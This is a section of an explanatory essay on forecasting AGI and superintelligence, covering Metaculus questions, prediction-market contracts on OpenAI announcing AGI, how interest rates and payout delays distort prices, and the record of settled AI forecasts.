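A commenter on the post argues that progress could slow at about human level. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which is most useful for reaching human ability. To go much further, they would need a similar amount of superhuman science and engineering, and producing some of it would take slow physical work such as building scientific instruments. This argument is weaker for mathematics and programming than for surgery or sport, because a system can often check its own answers in those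 two fields and learn from them. But Metaculus's definition requires all of these skills, so the date depends on the slowest one to develop.

In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even if self-improvement produced an extraordinarily intelligent AI system in a data centre, that system might lack the abilities needed to transform the economy straight away. Many people would call such a system superintelligent, but it would meet Metaculus's definition only if it could learn the missing skills within a week.

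Other Metaculus forecasts suggest that its users also expect the economy to lag behind AI's abilities. Five years after AGI, they expect world output to be growing by 7.4% a year, with an interquartile range of 3.4% to 11.6%. That would be very fast by historical standards, but modest for a world that probably already has an AI as good as the best human at everything. Such an AI could be too expensive to use widely, since the definition sets no limit on cost. Only 35 people answered, so the figure may just reflect a more sceptical group.

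### Bets and markets on superintelligence

Grilo offered to bet $10,000, adjusted for inflation, at even odds that the Metaculus superintelligence question would not resolve with a definite answer by the end of 2028. Taking the other side would suit someone who thinks superintelligence is more likely than not by that date.

Grilo wrote that he had offered similar bets to several prominent people without success, and he suspected that they did not really believe in early dates. Commenters gave other reasons for refusing. One noted that the question measures a gap from weak AGI, so a dispute over weak AGI could leave it unresolved even if superintelligence existed. Grilo replied that no money would change hands in that case. That is fair to both sides but makes the bet less attractive to someone who expects to be right. Another commenter expected to be dead if he won. The refusals are therefore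 weak evidence about what people believe. The typical Metaculus forecaster should have refused anyway, because even the simple sum of the medians has always been later than 2028.

On Manifold, *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* covers only superintelligence that arrives within six months of AGI and causes major social, political or environmental disruption within the same six months. Its roughly 20 traders put 84% on "after 2030 or never" and 20% on "before 2030", which adds up to 104%. They also rated the event slightly more likely before 2025 than before 2026, even though anything that happens before 2025 also happens before 2026. With so few traders, nobody had corrected these inconsistencies.

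In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects figures from Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 16% chance that a fast take-off would lead to superintelligence by 2050. This is broadly consistent with the Metaculus gap forecast, where forecasters put less than 25% on a gap of eight months or shorter. Neither forecast gives the overall chance of superintelligence by 2035, because both exclude slower routes to it.

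### Who could tell, and who would still be keeping score

No list of tests could establish that an AI can do "any task", though a single failure would disprove it. Several of the examples are also awkward to check, because professional leagues do not let robots compete and Nobel committees often wait decades before rewarding a discovery. The seven-day rule is about what the AI could learn, and probably only its developer would have the access and computing power to test that. Metaculus would have to rely on developers' claims, experts' opinions or effects too large to dispute, and its decision might come years after the system first existed.

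The starting point is just as debatable. If two reasonable judges disagree by 24 months about when weak AGI arrived, their answers for the gap will differ by the same amount, which is almost as long as the median gap.

Some markets avoid the problem by counting opinions. One on Manifold depends on when a majority of AI researchers think superintelligence has arrived. Another uses monthly polls of Manifold users, which define neither AGI nor superintelligence. It resolves no if seven months or more pass between the first month when more respondents say yes than no to AGI and the first such month for superintelligence. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed. Polls give a clear answer, but they date a change in opinion, which public argument could cause without any change in AI.

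Scoring also relies on forecasters valuing points equally whatever happens. Suppose someone believes superintelligence is 60% likely by 2035 but would care only half as much about their Brier score if it arrived. Their best strategy is to halve the 60%, giving 0.3 against 0.4 for the other outcome, and report 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%. Similar reasoning applies to bets whose winnings might be worth little afterwards. The extreme case is Metaculus's question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, which its 168 forecasters put at 1%. No forecaster would be alive to receive a score if the answer were yes.

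This probably distorts the superintelligence forecast only a little. Metaculus has scheduled the gap question to resolve in 2200, so people are more likely to answer it out of interest in the subject than for the points. They therefore have little reason to shade their forecasts, but the prospect of a bad score also does little to discourage careless ones.

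## Betting markets on AGI

Traders in a prediction market lose money when their forecasts are wrong, whereas careless forecasters on Metaculus, which pays no winnings, lose only points. Anyone who spots a bad price in a prediction market can also profit by trading against it. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest exchanges, take real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana. All three have offered markets on AGI, but the real-money contracts are about what OpenAI will announce, and the longest ends in 2029.

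### From a price to a probability

A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A "No" contract does the reverse. Ignoring fees and delays, someone who thinks the event is 70% likely should expect a "Yes" to pay 70 cents on average, so they expect to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. As people with different beliefs trade, the price settles somewhere among their probabilities.

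A prediction market has two prices, one for Yes and one for No. In late 2026 Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance that the AI company Anthropic would be worth between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion when it listed its shares. A Yes cost 68.3 cents and a No cost 37.3 cents. One of each always pays $1 in total, so buying a No at 37.3 cents is the same as selling a Yes at 62.7 cents. The displayed 65.5% is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. Someone who thought the chance was 64% would have expected to lose money by buying either side, so the price could stay at 65.5% even though they disagreed with it.

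### What the AGI contracts pay for

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces Kalshi's rule, under which the contract pays out if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI. OpenAI is also the source that verifies the outcome. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* gives Polymarket's rule, which also counts an announcement by an official company representative but allows "a consensus of credible reporting" as a second source. Neither rule defines AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* tracks the price of the same Polymarket contract.

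Manifold's *AGI When?* market resolves to the first year in which an AI can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test.

| Market | Event | Deadline | Price or forecast | Date | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi (Solflare) | OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2026 | 15% | Apr 2026 | – |
| Kalshi (Solflare) | OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2027 | 26% | Apr 2026 | – |
| Kalshi (Solflare) | OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2029 | 44% | Apr 2026 | – |
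| Polymarket (ClearMarket) | OpenAI or its representative announces AGI | End of 2026 | 12% | Jun 2026 | $78,000 |
| Manifold | An AI can pass a hard Turing test | None; last option is 2049 or later | Average year 2046 | May 2026 | 1.1 million mana |

The two exchanges roughly agree. If the monthly chance of an announcement is constant, a 15% chance in mid-April of an announcement by the end of the year should fall to between 12% and 13% by early June, because less time is left. In an undated article, apparently from late 2025, The Information reported chances of 11% to 15% across both exchanges for an announcement during the following year.

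None of these real-money contracts runs to 2035. Taken at face value, the Kalshi prices imply at least a 44% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI by then. They also imply about a 13% chance of an announcement in each year from 2027 to 2029, if OpenAI has not already made one. If that rate continued, the chance would reach 76% by the end of 2035, but nobody has bet on those later years.

An announcement is also a poor measure of capability. OpenAI could announce AGI early for publicity, or another company could build it first, in which case the contracts might never pay out. A change in a business deal can alter the odds too. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) describes how OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. On 27 April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run through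 2030 regardless of technological progress. That removed one financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI, and a reason for Microsoft to dispute the claim, without changing what any AI system could do.

### An announcement, or one man's opinion?

The wording of these contracts became important when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% on its standard set-up and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter quoting the news site Axios.

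Brockman's remark probably would not satisfy Kalshi's contract, because the company itself must make the announcement and he was giving a personal view. Polymarket's contract is less clear, because a company president speaking at a launch is presumably an official representative, but he did not quite say that OpenAI had created AGI. An older play-money market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, counted a claim by a top executive and named Brockman as an example, so it would probably have resolved as Yes if he had said the same thing in 2025.

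Polymarket settles its contract through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone else challenges it, and holders of UMA's digital token vote on disputes. ClearMarket notes that the AGI rule names several sources but has no way to resolve disagreements between them. That could matter if reporters treated Brockman's remark as an announcement and OpenAI denied it was one.

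It is unclear whether either exchange has ruled on the remark. The prices in the table all predate the launch, so they don't show how traders reacted to the remark. A rise after the launch would be ambiguous, since traders might have a higher opinion of Astra or might expect a generous ruling.

### The cost of waiting

Traders pay now for a contract that may not settle for years. At 4% interest, 35 cents grows to about 50 cents in nine years. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance will therefore pay at most 35 cents for a Yes that settles in nine years, and the same for a No, which costs 35 cents when Yes trades at 65. If the Yes price is between 35 and 65 cents, they have no reason to buy either side, so the price can stay well away from their estimate.

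Let p be the trader's probability of Yes, r the yearly interest rate and t the number of years until the contract pays out. A dollar guaranteed in t years is worth d = 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t today. The trader buys Yes contracts when the Yes price is below p × d and No contracts when it is above 1 − (1 − p) × d. The gap between these limits is 1 − d, which doesn't depend on p.

| Years to settlement | No-trade band for someone who believes 50% | No-trade band for someone who believes 10% |
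|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 52 cents | 10 to 13 cents |
| 3 | 44 to 56 cents | 9 to 20 cents |
| 9 | 35 to 65 cents | 7 to 37 cents |

Long-term market prices are least accurate for unlikely events. A nine-year contract could trade at 30 cents even if every trader thought the event only 10% likely, because nobody would want to lock up 70 cents for nine years betting against the event for a profit of 30 cents.

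The bands hold only if both sides wait until the deadline to be paid, but an announcement contract pays Yes holders as soon as the announcement comes. If a trader thinks an announcement has a 50% chance, spread evenly over nine years, the most they should pay for a Yes rises from 35 to about 42 cents. Buyers of No still wait the full nine years. The band becomes 42 to 65 cents, so the wait for payment tends to push the prices of such contracts up.

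The exchanges have tried to fix this by paying traders to hold their positions. In 2024 Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as spare cash, at a rate it can change. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% yearly reward for holders in selected long-dated markets. If the payment matches what traders could earn elsewhere, the band disappears. If they expect 8% a year from shares and the exchange pays 4%, a nine-year contract still has a band of about 29 cents, almost as wide as the original 30. People who expect AGI soon may expect even higher returns from chip makers' shares, so 4% is least likely to satisfy the traders who would otherwise push the price up.

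For existing contracts the problem is moderate. The longest Kalshi contract has about three years left, so the band is 11 cents without interest and narrower with it. Traders can also sell before the deadline if others come to agree with them. A contract on 2035 would be a much poorer guide, unless the exchange paid a competitive interest rate throughout and traders trusted it to stay in business that long.

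Winnings, like points on a superintelligence forecast, may also be worth less after the event. Someone who believes AGI is 50% likely but would value money half as much after it arrived should pay at most 33 cents for a Yes contract that pays $1, even if there is no delay. This lowers prices on AGI or superintelligence itself, but it should hardly affect a contract on an announcement, because a press release need not change anyone's wealth.

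### Thin trading, insiders and disputed rulings

By June 2026, 504 traders had made 3,371 transactions in Polymarket's AGI contract for that year, averaging about $23 each, according to Struct. The market had $9,139 of liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, so an order of a few thousand dollars could have moved the price a long way. The equivalent contract for 2025 attracted more trading, $358,000 in total, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. Other AI contracts can draw far more money. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports that traders had put more than $8.7 million through a Kalshi market on which company would have the best AI at the end of 2026.

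A small bet can move a thin market. On Manifold, a single bet of 500 mana cut the market's probability that OpenAI would claim AGI in 2025 from 23% to 15%. The site was offering new users 1,000 mana to start with. Somebody who wanted a striking AGI probability to quote could produce one with a small bet, and it would last until another trader bothered to correct it. There is no clear sign that anyone has done this with the AGI contracts, but small price movements in them deserve little weight.

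Interfering with how a contract is resolved may cost even less than moving its price. a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail*, by an investor in the industry, describes a contract on control of territory in Ukraine that depended on one online map, which somebody allegedly edited to influence the payout. In another market, traders bet over $200 million on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit. Several news outlets described his outfit as a suit, and the market first resolved as Yes, but UMA's token holders disputed this and the answer changed to No. Betting more money on AGI contracts would likewise not, by itself, settle what counts as AGI.

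Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only read the prices, because it adds information. An OpenAI employee who knew that an announcement was planned for next week could improve the price. But nobody at the company is likely to know what it will announce in 2029, so insiders help little with distant dates. Outsiders may also stay away for fear of trading against insiders, leaving the market thinner. If a contract depends on an announcement, an official representative could place a bet and then make the statement that wins it.

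OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, as Asterisk (2026) notes in a large study of Kalshi and Polymarket.

### Which markets tell readers anything useful

The Asterisk study started with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. It removed sports, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and other categories judged never to be useful, which left 13,500. AI tools then sorted these by five possible benefits: monitoring risks, interpreting news, predicting policy, checking leaders' claims and producing new information. Of the original markets, 6,797, or 3.5%, seemed potentially useful.

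Risk monitoring was the study's strongest category, with 2,821 markets, $3.8 billion in trades and readers who plainly wanted the answers, such as shipping companies during the 2026 Iran war. Forecasts of AI milestones belong in the "new information" category, where the study found a few dozen AI markets with $25 million in volume. It judged these markets "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision". Most were about which laboratory would have the top model on a given date, and some covered only a week. They also relied on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes for the answer they prefer. Asterisk says AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure.

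The author also tested whether heavier trading goes with better accuracy, by comparing prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with what happened. Heavily traded markets were more accurate among those lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no statistically significant relationship for shorter ones. This gives some reason to distrust thin AGI contracts, which usually run for longer than 90 days. However, the link may not be causal, since traders may prefer subjects that already have good information. Thin markets can also be badly wrong. Kalshi's early COVID markets averaged only $8,000 each, and one gave a 3% chance to a level of German cases that the country went on to exceed.

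The study could not compare the exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold because too few of their questions matched. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a Kalshi price on AGI to a Metaculus forecast just because money is involved. The author judged which markets are useful partly by taste, and revised the sorting criteria until satisfied with the result. The author also runs a company that sells AI forecasting, which is a reason for caution about the article's prediction that chatbots will displace the exchanges, but less of a reason to doubt the counts.

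The shortage of good questions about AI is unsurprising. Astral Codex Ten observes that the questions people most want answered are often distant, conditional or hard to resolve, while exchanges can make a lot of money from sports. A contract on AGI by 2035 would be both distant and hard to resolve.

### From 2031 to 2046 on Manifold

Manifold's *AGI When?* market covers the years beyond 2029, but its headline date needs careful reading. The expected year moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2046 by May 2026, even though AI had improved a great deal in the meantime and Metaculus's median for general AI had moved later by only about two years.

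The headline year is an average of the possible years, weighted by their probabilities. When it stood at 2031, one trader on Manifold added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year and the possibility that no AI ever passes, so moving 10 percentage points to it from 2029 adds two years to the headline.

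The comments suggest why traders might have moved towards the last option. Nobody seemed to have planned a test, and one trader thought no company would train an AI to lie well enough to pass. Metaculus's Turing tests face the same obstacles. The best hope of an early resolution was a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a machine would pass by 2029. The foundation that hosts the bet might organise a test, or one of them might concede.

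On this reading, the 15-year shift comes mostly from doubt that anyone will run a suitable test and very little from slower expected progress in AI. The market's rules require only that a capable system exist, but without a test it is hard to show that one does. But none of the comments explains the shift outright, and a change to the site may have contributed. The 2025 page lists bets on particular years, whereas the 2026 page shows some of the same bets only as "Yes".

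The Information reported that Manifold traders saw even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036. If that figure came from this market, the market's headline date was already moving later by the time of the article, which would make a sudden display fault less likely. The article would also have mistaken the average for a median.

An average of 2046 does put a limit on the chance by 2035. With the last option counted as 2049, the most probability that could fall by the end of 2035 is

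(2049 − 2046) ÷ (2049 − 2035) = 3 ÷ 14 ≈ 21%.

The limit rises to 30% if the last option is counted as 2050 and rounding is allowed for. About a year earlier, traders had put 62% on the years up to 2029 alone. If the traders' prices mainly reflected the lack of a test, neither the limit nor the year 2046 is a good estimate of when AI will have the ability.

### Interest rates as a market on AI

Share prices are hard to interpret as forecasts of AI progress, although they seem to offer a deeper market. On the next trading day after the head of the chip maker Nvidia said that Astra had achieved AGI, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15% (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the leading AI laboratories are private, and that competition could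 keep the industry's profits low even if the technology succeeds.

Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors who expected transformative AI would save less now, whether they thought it would bring rapid growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer later have less need to save, and people who expect to die have little use for savings. With fewer savers, borrowers must offer higher rates. In a simple version of the theory,

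real rate ≈ impatience + θ × growth + yearly extinction risk,

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Halperin's rule of thumb, which Roytburg reports, sets θ at about 1, so each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to the real rate.

Using real interest rates to gauge expectations of AGI avoids several problems with AGI contracts. Government bond markets are enormous, and no committee has to decide what counts as AGI. An investor who thinks rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors agree, perhaps years before any AGI exists. In their original online essay, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

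Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, according to Roytburg, but AI is only one possible explanation. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows large jumps after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the Iran war.

In May 2026, the real interest rate for a five-year loan running from mid-2031 to mid-2036 was about 2%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*. If transformative AI would make growth eight points faster and so raise that rate from 1% to 9%, a promise of $1 at the end of the five years would cost 95.1 cents without transformative AI and 65.0 cents with it. At 2% the promise costs 90.6 cents, which is the weighted average of those two prices if faster growth has a 15% chance.

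The implied chance of explosive growth depends heavily on what the rate would be without AI, which nobody can observe. If it would be 2%, the implied chance is zero, and if it would be 0%, the chance is about 30%. The actual rate is therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth in 2031 to 2036, but it cannot distinguish a 5% chance from a 25% one. It also gives no probability of AGI by the end of 2035, since AGI could arrive without such growth.

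Economists also disagree about which way AI should move rates. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the bond manager PIMCO, reports that long-term real rates tended to fall around major AI news, based on a study that included 43 days of important model releases. On the simplest reading of Chow and colleagues' theory, investors thought transformative AI less likely after those releases. PIMCO suggests instead that uncertainty about AI makes people save more and buy safe assets, which would lower rates even if growth eventually rose. For instance, a worker who fears losing a job to AI has good reason to save even if the economy as a whole is about to get richer.

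Other researchers expect the opposite. Blockworks describes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which the prospect of transformative AI causes a rush for assets and raises interest rates sharply. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that policymakers at the US central bank have also debated what AI means for interest rates. If precautionary saving is strong enough, rates could be low even if people widely believe AGI is near, and the bond market would then be a poor guide to when it will arrive.

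## The record on settled AI questions

Nobody can yet score forecasts of general AI, but many narrower questions that forecasters answered about AI have been settled. They covered test scores, company revenues, computer hardware and numbers of published papers, and most were about outcomes a few months to two years ahead. On Metaculus, the crowd did better than a coin toss on AI but much worse than on other subjects. In 2022, forecasters in another contest badly underestimated progress on two important benchmarks. A third group's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were much closer, but the group did not foresee how fast AI companies' revenues would grow.

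### Is 0.207 close to chance?

Vasco Grilo noted in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (March 2023) that the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237 on questions about artificial intelligence. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so Grilo described these forecasts as close to random.

Metaculus replied that the figure covered only some of its AI questions. Four AI categories contained 64 settled yes-or-no questions, with about 10,500 forecasts from 2,052 users. The community prediction scored 0.207 on these questions, and the site's now-retired weighted prediction, which also pushed the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. A month after the first post, Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, also used the wider set and got 0.210 and 0.160, respectively.

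Each such score can be read as the confidence level of a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If that forecaster gives every event a chance of either p or 1 − p, their expected score is p × (1 − p).

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibrated forecaster with the same expected score always gives |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Community prediction, narrower AI category | 0.237 | 39% or 61% |
| Community prediction, 64 AI questions | 0.207 | 29% or 71% |
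| Weighted prediction, 64 AI questions | 0.182 | 24% or 76% |
| Community prediction, all subjects | 0.127 | 15% or 85% |

Grilo interpreted the scores differently, noting that someone who gives 54.2% to everything that happens and 45.8% to everything that doesn't also scores 0.210. Grilo argued that replacing 50% with such numbers rarely changes a decision. But that person is always on the right side of 50%, which no real crowd is. A crowd that says 70% and is right 70% of the time gets the same score, and a 70% chance often changes decisions. Metaculus's calibration check is consistent with this more favourable reading, though 64 questions are too few to confirm it.

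Luck probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between answering 30% and 70% would expect to score 0.29, and would score 0.207 or better over 64 independent questions well under one time in a thousand. AI questions are not independent, so the true chance is higher. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated community prediction, which scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Harder questions may therefore partly explain why the community prediction scored worse on AI than on other subjects.

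A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who knows only what share of such questions resolve yes. In the narrower category that share was 36.5%, and forecasting 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. However, forecasters cannot know the share in advance. Grilo tested a rule that used only the outcomes of earlier questions in the same categories, and it scored 0.248 on AI, clearly worse than the crowd. "Near chance" is therefore a fair description of the crowd's record in the narrower category but too harsh for the full set of questions.

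The crowd's advantage also seems to disappear in longer-range forecasts. In the narrower category, the community prediction averaged 0.240 over 21 questions six months before settlement and 0.254 over 13 questions a year before. The weighted prediction scored 0.119 and 0.107 at the same points. Thirteen questions are too few to prove much, but the difference matters because Metaculus's current AGI dates come from the community prediction, which had the weaker record on AI.

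### Which way the errors ran

A Brier score does not show whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little. An outside analysis in July 2021 checked for bias in either direction. It used the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, since later forecasts can look impressive merely because the answer has become obvious.

The forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of 41 possible AI developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, a count this low would occur about 2.5% of the time. But one slow year for AI can make several forecasts fail together, so the evidence that people expected too much is weaker than this percentage suggests.

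Date questions settle sooner when the event comes early, so looking only at settled ones can make forecasts seem biased towards late dates. In six of the seven settled date questions, the event had come sooner than forecasters expected, so the analyst also counted the questions still open. Forecasters had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by mid-2021, but only two had happened, or three if one question should have been resolved. This sample is tiny, but it tests Metaculus's AI dates more directly than any average over yes-or-no questions.

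Forecasters were too confident on numerical questions. Of the 16 that have settled, eight showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower progress. Only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight would have fallen if the forecasts had been well calibrated. Both were counts of papers published on a topic, which forecasters can estimate fairly well by extending the trend.

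Metaculus reported better results on a larger set of 88 numerical questions, using the continuous ranked probability score. This score turns a numerical forecast into many yes-or-no forecasts (will the value be below 10, below 11, and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096 and the weighted prediction 0.103, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly across the allowed range. Metaculus put the chance of luck producing this advantage below 0.1%. That baseline is easy to beat, though, because anyone who knows the subject can rule out much of the range. Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the reply, acknowledged in the comments that the crowd's worst numerical forecasts on AI had been overconfident, and that pushing them further from the middle made them worse.

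The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament from Metaculus, with prize money and 111 questions about AI. By June 2023, 69 had settled, enough to compare forecasts of different kinds of progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, but that error was small enough to be due to chance.

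This suggests that AI was getting better at tests faster than people expected while attracting less money and research than predicted. Prieto himself doubts that reading. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of papers over six months depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or shortly after it, when far less money was going into AI.

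Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" in this tournament. About 70% of its final forecasts were better than an even spread of probability. An even spread has a logarithmic score of zero, and the tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions. Accuracy was about the same whether the answer came within a year of the last forecast or around two years after it, which is mildly encouraging for longer forecasts. But the errors were large. When forecasters expected too much, the outcome was more likely to fall in the lowest 10% of their probability distribution than between that point and the median. For a calibrated forecaster, the lowest 10% would hold only a quarter as many outcomes as the stretch from there to the median.

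### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began a contest in August 2021 to test whether forecasters could predict benchmark scores. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays them for accuracy, predicted the best score that any AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. The table shows the first year's results.

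| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU outcomes both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, the best system was already close to 52%, the forecasters' median for 2025. By 2025, AI systems were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem sample from the same benchmark.

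The 12.7% forecast for the MATH benchmark was far too low only because Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, appeared on the day the question settled. A day earlier, the forecast would have been somewhat too high. The forecasters' mistake was giving almost no probability to a sudden jump, and that would have been a mistake even if Minerva had appeared a week late.

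Some of the error could come from Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a forecast could be, or from careless answers, since the average prize was only about $80 per person for each benchmark. But Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, also expected much slower progress. Steinhardt separately paid them about $2,500 for forecasts with no limit on width, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

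In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with those of other groups. By the end of June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had given a 41% chance of a lower MATH score and a 66% chance of a lower MMLU score, so both results were well within the range he expected. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar but slightly higher, and he judged them a little better than his own. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was only 72.5%, and the result was again far outside their range.

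Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with Hypermind last. Because the XPT participants had forecast 2024 rather than 2023, he judged them partly by how far their forecasts were from Metaculus's newer ones. That is a weak test, but the outcomes later supported ranking the experts above the superforecasters. The experts had given the eventual MATH result a 21.4% chance and the superforecasters 9.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

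The results also changed Steinhardt's opinion of machine-learning researchers. After the first year, he had thought they would have done even worse than Hypermind, based only on his own surprise and conversations with colleagues. When experts gave formal probabilities for the XPT, they did better than the generalists. He suggests that effort made the difference, and that experts who volunteer to forecast may also be better at it than other experts.

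This ranking rests on only two benchmarks, and one of the competitors drew it up. To learn more from them, Steinhardt also checked whether scores had risen for the reasons he had given in advance. For MATH, he attributed about 11 percentage points of the year's improvement to GPT-4's size, its training data and a better balance between the two. He attributed another 8 to training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions. He had predicted most of these sources but had forgotten that newer models would also learn from more data. His forecast therefore reflected more than luck, though with better luck this omission could have gone unnoticed.

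### The forecasts for 2025

A later survey tested forecasters who took rapid AI progress seriously. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people what would happen by the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI analysed the answers. The 421 participants were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had worked in it for five years or less.

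Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents were unrepresentative of AI researchers, and even more so of the public. They were probably closer to the people who answer Metaculus's questions on AGI.

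Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges contained it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
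| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

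Epoch AI's conclusion that the median benchmark forecasts were mostly right is a little generous. Forecasters expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points, but the actual rise was 47. The OSWorld forecast looked close when Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3%, but a later correction doubled the error to almost 13 points. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks during the year, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

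The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported that it had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was roughly 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. Pooling the two groups brought the overall median close to the right answer.

Participants' explanations suggest why they underestimated Cybench scores. Some stressed how hard the test was without checking how fast scores had been rising, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking. On SWE-bench Verified they overestimated scores, expecting them to keep climbing quickly until nearly every problem was solved.

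Despite these errors, participants' ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, almost exactly the intended 80%. This is a clear improvement on the 2021 and 2022 forecasts, though only about a third of participants gave valid ranges, and five results from a single year are a small sample.

The revenue forecast was the biggest miss, partly because the survey's baseline was out of date. The $4.7 billion baseline used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

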